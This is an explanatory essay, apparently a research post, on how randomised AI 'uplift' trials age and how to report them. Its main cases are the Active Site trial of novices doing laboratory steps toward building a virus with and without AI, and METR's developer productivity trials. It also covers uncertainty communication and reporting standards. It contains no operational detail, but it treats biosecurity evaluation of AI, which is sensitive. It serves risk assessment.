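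Even the performance of people working without AI may change over time. People who have come to depend on AI may do worse without it than they once did. The gap between people with and without AI would then grow even if those with AI achieved no more than before.

### Why a null result usually ages faster

A null result from a well-run trial sets an upper limit on uplift, but that limit may soon be too low because better models, better tools and more skilled users all raise uplift. A finding of uplift sets a lower limit, which still holds after these changes. If a model helped novices in 2025, people who can still use that model in the same way can still get at least that much help.

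That reasoning fails if people can no longer use the model in the same way, for example because the developer has added filters or withdrawn it. It also fails when the decision is about what a model adds to existing tools, because those tools may have caught up. And if the original finding was a chance result from a small trial, it was never a reliable lower limit.

Some null results stay informative about newer models for longer than others. If a trial shows that uplift is at most a 10% increase, models can improve a lot before the increase reaches a doubling, whereas a trial that can exclude only a tripling may already have missed a doubling. The next model may also change the result if participants failed because the model gave them wrong advice, but better advice may not help much if they lacked manual skill.

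### The Active Site result a year later

Active Site's trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and METR counted four new frontier models launched during those eight weeks. Hong and colleagues published the results in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the trial ended. The paper therefore describes its finding as one about mid-2025 models and calls for continued measurement in the laboratory.

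People disagreed about why the AI group had done no better. Some thought the result confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The first explanation suggests that the null result will last, and the second that it will soon be out of date.

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues published evidence for the second explanation. They looked at the part of the DNA assembly task that people could do on a computer, before any bench work, where they expected models to be most useful. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had requested the right ones. Since only 12 went on to succeed, hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options, with the right ones somewhere among them. The team went back to the laboratory notebooks to see what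 each person had actually used in their final attempt:

| Participants with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right selection | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate at the bench is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as the maximum, since nobody can know whether the people with the wrong materials would have failed anyway. The 29 who got everything right on paper may also have been more careful workers.

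The team also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. Because of the second change, a novice may now need less skill with AI to get a good answer.

We can roughly estimate how much the corrected advice might matter. If all 60 people had used the right materials and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes among the 77, or 32%. In the control group, 14 of 76 people succeeded (18%), so the risk ratio would rise from 0.85 to about 1.75. If the people whom the models had misled were only half as good at the bench as the others, the ratio would be about 1.3. Both estimates assume that participants would have followed the better advice, and we can't tell from the notebooks how good the misled participants were at the bench.

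The reanalysis therefore suggests that uplift is higher now, but it doesn't measure the increase. The calculation also covers only one of the three core tasks, and a person who completes one task may still fail at the next. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested novices with 2026 models. Until one does, the 2025 result is good evidence about the models that participants used but weak evidence that current models give little help.

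### METR's trials with software developers

Software development is one of the few fields where the same organisation has run a second trial after the models improved. METR ran its first trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes how each developer listed real tasks and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

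In METR's trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. METR (2025) later said it considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". The first conclusion will probably also last longer, because new models are less likely to change how well people judge their own speed than how fast they work.

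METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates of the effect of AI on the time a task took:

| Trial and participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
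| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results is statistically significant, but the change between the first two rows is clearer than either later result alone. If the intervals are 95% intervals and the estimates are independent, the ratio of task time with AI to task time without it fell by about 31%, with an interval of roughly 5% to 50%. A reader who saw only "no significant effect" for the second trial would miss this change. The comparison is rough because the developers chose different tasks, six of the original 16 did not take part again, and models, tools and users' skill all changed at the same time.

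METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI use.

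Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other half, for an average saving of 30%. If the developer withholds half of the second group from the trial, the measured saving will be only about 23%. METR's estimates are therefore probably too low, and the bias is likely to grow as AI improves. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) explores how large the bias could be. It assumes high speed-ups for the kinds of tasks and developers that were missing and arrives at a speed-up of about 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's data overall. The 20% figure is meant as a test of the selection problem, not a best guess.

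Developers who ran several AI agents at once often couldn't say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. Some also produced work of a different quality with AI. When people change how they work, a study's outcome measure can go out of date as well as its estimate.

METR does not appear to have published a newer controlled trial of developers. In early 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had increased the value of their work (METR, 2026). The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording, while the median for speed was 3 times. On one value question, respondents put the increase at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The trend is plausible, but the first trial is a good reason not to trust the exact figures. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial,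 gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined. METR was also able to check the public work of two people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures, and it was confident that both had overstated it.

Other recent estimates have the same weakness or avoid it by measuring something else. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree. In November, METR reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive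 on average, while benchmark scores for the company's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

None of these figures replaces a trial. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that, according to METR, an experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative but is hard to organise. Such an experiment may also get more expensive, because working without AI takes people longer and longer compared with what they are used to.

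METR is considering paying more for a shorter, more intensive experiment, or setting the tasks itself so that developers can't withhold any. It could also have each developer use AI for all tasks or none. Developers would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but fewer people might join and effects would be harder to detect. Active Site's trial already had set tasks and separate groups, but a repeat could still miss people unwilling to spend eight weeks without AI, who may be the ones who would benefit most from using it.

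### Reusing old conversations and linking trials to benchmarks

Since repeating a trial is slow, analysts may try to update the old result instead. One inexpensive way is to give a new model the messages that participants sent to the old one. For each message, the analysts supply the conversation up to that point, collect the new model's answer and have experts grade it alongside the old model's answer, without knowing which model wrote which. This tests the new model on the vague or mistaken questions that real novices asked. Several of Paskov's interviewees pointed out that uplift studies produce unusually detailed logs, which make this kind of analysis possible.

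The method works best for single answers, because a participant who received a better answer would have asked something different next, and the rest of the old conversation would no longer fit. Analysts could have another AI system play the participant from then on, but it might ask better questions than a novice would.

Analysts should also choose the messages at random. If they test the new model only on questions that the old one got wrong, it cannot do worse than the old model. Suppose a model has about a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. On a second try at the questions it got wrong, it will answer about half correctly, even though it has not improved. Including the questions it first answered correctly would reveal this, because it would now get about half of those wrong.

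Replays measure the quality of advice. To estimate a success rate from that, analysts also need to know how often people follow good advice and can carry it out, and measuring this requires human participants.

METR proposes a broader link, in which occasional trials check whether benchmarks predict uplift, and analysts then use benchmarks to estimate the uplift from models released between trials. If trials had measured uplift for several models with different benchmark scores, analysts could plot uplift against score and estimate a new model's uplift from its score. There is not yet enough data to do this. The largest laboratory trial, by Active Site, let participants switch between models from three companies, so it gives at most one point on the plot, which can't show how uplift changes with benchmark score.

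Uplift can also rise without any change in a model's benchmark scores if people get better at using the model. On a virology troubleshooting test, leading experts scored 22% on average, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% alone, according to Hindustan Times. Novices' uplift could therefore rise a great deal if they just learned to use the models' existing abilities. Benchmarks also have a maximum score. METR observes that models beat most biology benchmarks within months, and after that a model can become more helpful without scoring noticeably higher. However, METR also notes that scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together across subjects, which gives some reason to think that a trial on one kind of task can inform estimates for others.

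### Deciding when a result expires

A developer can decide in advance when to stop relying on a reassuring result. The simplest rule is a fixed date, such as six months after the last session, which is easy to check but doesn't account for how much the models have changed. Another rule is to stop when a new model beats the tested ones by a set amount, such as five points, on a chosen benchmark. The benchmark has to leave room for improvement, because no model can beat a score of 98% by five points. A fixed date is therefore a useful backup.

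A trigger can also be based on the reasons for the original result. For Active Site's trial, a sensible trigger would have been a model that reliably avoided the wrong advice about materials. Findings by Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that 2026 models meet that condition, at least for several of the most important mistakes. A developer who had adopted this trigger would now have to stop citing the trial as evidence that a new model gives little help.

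The trial's results would go out of date at different times. The control group's success rate does not depend on how good the models are, so it would remain useful until the internet without AI tools, or the people using it, had changed substantially.

If the trigger for expiry is too sensitive, trials become useless for approving releases. If any new frontier model cancelled the result, Active Site's result would have expired four times before the last session. Developers also need to say what happens after expiry. Under a cannot-rule-out standard, the safeguards that the old result had made unnecessary would be required again until someone produced new evidence. A finding of uplift should not expire in the same way, or a developer could drop its safeguards by waiting.

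### Repeating the trial

METR proposes a large trial about every six months, and more often later. At the Active Site trial's price of $1.9 million, two a year would cost $3.8 million. AI companies could share the cost, or government AI institutes could run the trials. METR expects most costs to be fixed, so adding another model for participants to use should be fairly simple. Staffing is a greater obstacle than cost. METR thinks a team could now work faster than the first one did, but a regular series would need a permanent organisation with experienced operations staff. METR limits the proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse.

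Publishing sooner could help more than running additional trials. If trials end every six months and each takes another six months to publish, as Active Site's did, the newest published result will be between six and twelve months old. Running trials twice as often would reduce this to between six and nine months. Keeping the original schedule but reporting each result within a month would reduce it to between one and seven months. A team could give developers and governments a preliminary result soon after the last session and publish the full paper later.

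Regularly repeating a trial the size of Active Site's would not solve the problem of low statistical power. Detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10% would take between four and five such trials. At two a year, the fifth would end two years after the first, when participants would be using very different models. Analysts could still combine the trials, but they would have to estimate how uplift had changed between them.

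METR also mentions a "continuous" trial, which would keep recruiting new participants as companies release new models. The team would not have to start over for each model, and it could see a trend develop. But with 150 participants every six months and a new model every two months, each model would have only about 25 people in its group. At a 5% success rate, the team would expect about one success per model. The team would also have to keep assigning new people to the control group, because comparing a new model's users with controls from a year earlier would mix up the effect of the model with changes in the participants and the internet.

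### How the range of possible effects widens

Until results from a new trial are available, a decision-maker can keep using the old estimate but add uncertainty for each new generation of models. The pooled estimate from the Active Site trial is a convenient starting point. The logarithm of its risk ratio has an average of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.32 in the earlier bell-curve approximation.

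Suppose each new generation typically multiplies the ratio by 1.2, but the change varies, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the logarithmic scale. About two-thirds of generations would then multiply the ratio by something between 0.93 and 1.54. If the changes are independent, the average rises by 0.18 (the logarithm of 1.2) each time, and the standard deviation after k generations is:

√(0.32² + k × 0.25²)

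The table compares this with a second case, in which the changes vary just as much but the typical change is zero:

| Generations since the trial | 95% range, typical gain of 20% | Chance of more than doubling | 95% range, no typical gain | Chance of more than doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 to 2.6 | 13% | 0.74 to 2.6 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.75 to 3.7 | 33% | 0.63 to 3.1 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.79 to 5.1 | 50% | 0.55 to 3.5 | 22% |
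| 3 | 0.84 to 6.9 | 63% | 0.48 to 4.0 | 25% |

Even in the second case, the chance that AI more than doubles success is nearly twice as high after three generations, because the result becomes weaker evidence about the current model. A safeguard whose burden equals 20% of the harm it would avert was not worth applying when the trial ended, but it becomes worthwhile after one generation in the first case and after two in the second.

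The 0.74 to 2.6 in the first row comes from a trial, but the 1.2 and the 0.25 are invented. To estimate them, analysts would need several laboratory trials of the same design with successive models, and there has been only one. METR's developer trials show that an effect can change a lot within a year, but they were in a different field and had serious selection problems. In Anthropic's virology trials, experts had more critical failures with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, and fewer again with Mythos Preview, which gives some support for assuming that changes vary and can go either way.

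The calculation also assumes that each generation's change is independent of the others. If the typical gain is uncertain, any error in estimating it accumulates over generations, and the range widens faster. With a standard deviation of 0.15 for the typical gain, the range after three generations would be about 0.6 to 9.5. Generations also vary in length. Infobae reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An analyst who used the older pace to convert generations into months would widen the range too slowly.

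Finally, a risk ratio has a maximum. In the Active Site trial, 55% of the control group succeeded at growing cells, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8. The calculation works better for tasks at which few people succeed without AI. For common outcomes, an analyst could apply the same method to the odds ratio, which has no maximum.

A new trial would narrow the range again, but the old result would still be useful. If a team repeated the trial after three generations and measured the ratio as precisely as before, the best combined estimate would put about a quarter of the weight on the old result, adjusted for the typical gain. If the old result had not aged, it would get half the weight.

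## How to report an uncertain and ageing result

Decision-makers can allow for a trial's age and uncertainty only if both appear in the report they read. Active Site's trial has at least three public accounts (the research paper, a summary for general readers and a press article), and each could lead a reader to a different mistake.

### One trial, three accounts

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues report no significant difference in completion of the core tasks, giving the two success rates and a p-value but no interval for the difference. The abstract's only interval for a success ratio, 0.74 to 2.62, comes from the unplanned analysis of all five tasks. They conclude that AI models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. A reader could easily take this to mean that the trial ruled out a substantial increase, but it did not rule out even a doubling.

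Active Site is more open about chance in its summary, warning that the intervals are wide and that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. But it gives the pooled model's range of 0.69 to 2.4 straight after the two success rates, so a reader would naturally assume the range belongs to the planned comparison and think the trial more precise than it was. It also says that single tasks were more informative because their success rates were closer to 50%. That fits growing cells, but far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, producing the virus or measuring RNA.

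Hindustan Times reported that AI models "provided no significant uplift". In everyday English "significant" means large or important, so many readers will conclude that the trial showed AI made no important difference. The article gives the number of people who succeeded, but no interval to correct that impression. It also reports that participants who leaned heavily on chatbots did no better than those who used them sparingly. This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because nobody assigned participants to heavy or light use, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

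The article handles the result's age better. It reports that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong answers, and that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. It also quotes two of the researchers. Joe Torres thinks the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background, while Luca Righetti thinks nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices produced a virus. These views are compatible, because Torres is talking about what AI added and Righetti about what novices could do with or without it. A reader who misses the distinction may think that AI enabled those novices to succeed, although some of them worked without it.

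### Does a range cost the writer trust?

Writers sometimes leave out intervals because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

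In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Their average ratings were:

| | Estimate only | With a range | With the sentence |
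|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The vague sentence reduced trust much more than the range did. On the BBC site, giving a range around the unemployment rate made the figure seem slightly less certain to readers but did not significantly change their trust in it or in the statisticians.

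These experiments also show why a null result is not evidence of no effect. In the first one, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.21 points, but the fall was not significant, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.43 to a rise of 0.01. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments, they found a small but significant fall of 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague sentence.

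A larger study gave similar results. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly affect trust in its source. Adding a vague sentence instead lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. The 10% to 34% range is nearly as wide, relative to its estimate, as the interval for Active Site's pooled estimate, so the finding is not limited to precise statistics. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, ranges around current and projected deaths did not significantly lower trust in the numbers or their source.

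But readers may notice a range without taking in how wide it is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range in their second experiment, participants did not see the number as significantly more or less uncertain. An uplift report therefore has to explain what each end of the range would mean for the decision.

In both papers, members of the public rated how much they trusted a statistic. Officials and company leaders read uplift reports under more pressure and sometimes have a stake in the result. The experiments are good evidence that giving a range does little harm to a writer's credibility, but they did not test whether it helps people make better decisions.

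### What readers understand by "unlikely"

Many organisations express uncertainty in words with official definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and give their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant.

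Few people's answers matched the IPCC's definitions. For "very likely", only 3% of people who had not seen the official table gave a range wholly above 90%, and only 6% of those who could open the table at any time did. People tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and found the same pattern (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). The study drew nearly 11,000 responses, according to Budescu's *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016). People understood the terms better when the numerical range appeared beside the word in every sentence, and Budescu recommends that the IPCC always print it there.

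The official definitions of probability words are part of the problem. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) based new definitions on how people ordinarily use these words. Readers understood them better than those used by the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. But the improvement was limited. Budescu reports that about 40% of interpretations matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

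Misreadings of this size can reverse a release decision. Suppose a safety team writes that a model is "very unlikely" to give dangerous uplift and means 5%. If a safeguard is worth applying only when the probability is above 10%, the developer should leave it out, but an executive who takes the phrase to mean 20% would add it. The executive could also err in the other direction, taking "likely" to mean 60% when the team meant 85%.

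*Verbal probabilities* notes that some doctors and intelligence analysts prefer words to numbers because a number can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. That is a real danger when an estimate rests on nine successes, but a range such as "between 5% and 20%" also avoids it, and readers can use the range in calculations.

### Three systems for grading evidence

A probability doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that nobody has tested and to a coin that has landed heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses, but another run of tosses could change the first estimate far more. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and doctors each have a system for reporting both the probability and the quality of the evidence.

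The IPCC rates likelihood, the probability of an outcome, separately from confidence, which runs from very low to very high and reflects how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. For the Active Site trial, the likelihood would be the 85.5% probability that AI helped with a typical task. Confidence in that figure would be low because it comes from one small trial and an analysis that the team chose afterwards.

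Dethier (2023) points out in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with both frequentist and Bayesian statistics, so the same likelihood term can describe different kinds of number. An uplift report could make the same mistake by treating a 95% confidence interval as a 95% probability. It should name the method beside each figure.

American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which also defines probability terms but uses different bands from the IPCC's. The 85.5% probability would be "likely" for the IPCC and "very likely" for a US analyst, which is another reason to print the number. ICD 203 also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse "we have high confidence" with "it will probably happen".

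Two other requirements in ICD 203 would be more useful for uplift studies. Analysts must explain any change from an earlier judgement. Had this rule applied to Anthropic, it would have had to account for the two sets of Opus 4.5 results it published. Analysts should also identify, where appropriate, signs that would change the judgement. For an ageing trial, one such sign might be that a model no longer makes the mistakes that misled participants.

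Medicine's GRADE system comes closest to what uplift studies need. It rates the certainty of evidence about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and drops one or more levels for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirectness, imprecision or signs that researchers left some results unpublished. Evidence is indirect when the people, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those the decision concerns.

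The same trial can therefore get different ratings for different questions. Its evidence on how much mid-2025 models helped novices like the participants starts at high and might lose two levels for imprecision, which leaves it at low. Its evidence on how much current models would help an attacker would also lose at least one level for indirectness, which takes it to very low. Other raters might deduct less, but they would have to say where they disagreed.

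The trials that teams never publish are a further reason for caution.

A hurried reader could mistake GRADE's "very low certainty" for "very low risk", so a report should write "very weak evidence about the risk" and never give the rating alone.

### What an uplift report should contain

No established reporting standard covers AI uplift trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks, and an appendix with provisional recommendations for trials with people, based on interviews with researchers who had run them. The appendix recommends that teams explain how they chose the task, how they defined terms such as "novice", how they recruited participants and what the study had too little power to show. It also recommends describing any training in AI use, the models and tools supplied, whether safeguards were on, and what the team did to stop control participants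 from using AI.

Some of the benchmark criteria suit trials just as well. STREAM recommends that developers state which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they wrote this down before seeing the data. Developers should also disclose how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed. These details would help outsiders judge a borderline result such as the one for Opus 4.5.

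The appendix does not ask for an expiry condition, or for effects in both absolute and relative terms. With those added, a report would need at least the following:

| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model versions, dates of access, tools and safety filters | Readers apply the result to a different model, as they might if Anthropic had not disclosed that it tested an early version of Sonnet 4 |
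| Number of participants, recruitment, skills and AI experience | Outsiders can't calculate the uncertainty, as with Anthropic's trial of Opus 4.5 |
| What the control group could use, and how many broke the rules | A small gap may only mean that both groups had AI |
| Absolute and relative effects, with intervals | Either one alone can make the data look more conclusive |
| Smallest effect that matters, and the chance of detecting it | Readers can't tell a reassuring null result from an uninformative one |
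| Every change to the plan, and its date | Readers can't tell whether the team moved a limit after seeing the data |
| Routes, people and tools not tested | Readers take no uplift on one route as no uplift on any |
| What would make the result obsolete | Developers go on citing it after the models have changed |

A label such as "mid-2025 models" is too imprecise to date a result. Active Site's participants began with models including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. They got GPT-5 on 7 August, with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about Opus 4.1, although participants had access to it. Readers can see this because Hong and colleagues give the dates.

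Sample sizes also affect how experts judge a study. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* reports that people with doctorates gave psychology studies with large samples an average confidence rating of 72.5, and those with small samples 49.8. A company that leaves out the number of participants withholds information that its most qualified readers would use to judge the study.

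*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name the people, tasks, setting and AI system to which they expect a finding to apply, and say what further evidence they would need to extend it. This makes the researchers responsible for stating the limits of their claim, so readers don't have to guess them.

A decision-maker needs the few items that could change the choice. The full list belongs in the main document, where specialists can check it.

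### What security can justify withholding

A complete report could help an attacker. STREAM recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of the public version, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body in the report.

The case for secrecy is strongest for details that would help someone make a weapon, such as the exact tasks in a realistic weapons exercise, the model's best answers, or the step at which AI helped most. Group sizes, intervals, trial dates and the rules for the control group reveal none of this. The Active Site paper includes enough figures for outsiders to check the analysis, and an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security approved its publication after assessing the risks. Active Site used low-risk materials, though, so a company that runs a more realistic exercise may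 have to withhold more.

A clear finding of large uplift is the hardest to report. Even without technical details, publishing it could encourage people to try misusing the model. A developer might reasonably delay publication until its safeguards are in place, but if companies publish null results immediately and hold back alarming ones, the public record becomes misleading. Registering each trial publicly before it starts would reduce this problem, because outsiders would know a result exists even if they can't see it.

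An outside body's statement can make up for much of the missing detail if the body has the data, the original plan and the right to publish a disagreement. A body that has read only the developer's summary can confirm very little.

A report should say which routes the team could not lawfully test, which it lacked the time or money to test, and which it tested but is withholding the results of. Hindustan Times reports, for example, that making components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Another team could fill only the gaps left by a lack of time or money, and an outside reviewer with access could check only the withheld results.

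### A statement for December 2026

A decision-maker in December 2026 could receive this account of the Active Site trial:

> Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks representing steps in building a virus. Four of the 77 with unfiltered AI chatbots and the internet completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone. The 95% intervals for the effect of AI run from 10 fewer to 7 more completions per 100 people, and from a quarter to 2.6 times the success rate without AI. An unplanned analysis of all five tasks gives about a 13% chance that AI at least doubled success on a typical task. The trial did not cover experienced scientists, AI agents or obtaining materials. Models released in 2026 avoid several mistakes that misled participants. The trial is therefore weak evidence about novices using mid-2025 models and very weak evidence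 about current models, and it cannot show that a current model is safe. This statement is due for review when results from a trial of 2026 models are published.

The date comes first because it limits everything that follows. "Unfiltered" means that the safety filters were off, so the result doesn't describe a public chatbot with its filters on. The statement gives the results as numbers of people because the percentages, 5.2% against 6.6%, don't show that only nine people succeeded.

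The text omits the word "significant" because its everyday meaning would mislead readers. It gives intervals instead, in both absolute and relative terms. With these intervals, a text this short doesn't need a separate figure for statistical power, though the full report should still include one.

The 13% is there because an interval alone doesn't give a decision-maker a probability to work with. It is labelled "unplanned" so that readers treat it with caution. Choosing it over the 7% for completing all three core tasks is a value judgement, which is defensible when missing a danger would be worse than a false alarm. The full report should give both figures.

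The list of what the trial did not cover includes only gaps that could change a release decision. The sentence about 2026 models relies on the later analysis of participants' chats. It does not claim that uplift has risen, because nobody has measured that in a laboratory. "Weak" and "very weak" follow the GRADE ratings and are explicitly applied to the evidence, so that readers don't think they describe the risk.

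The sentence "It cannot show that a current model is safe" prevents the most dangerous misreading. A developer with the opposite bias might want the statement to say that the trial cannot show a current model to be dangerous. That is equally true, and a regulator considering a costly restriction should add it. The statement's last sentence names an event instead of a date because the follow-up trial could be late, and a fixed date might pass before there is anything better to replace the statement with.
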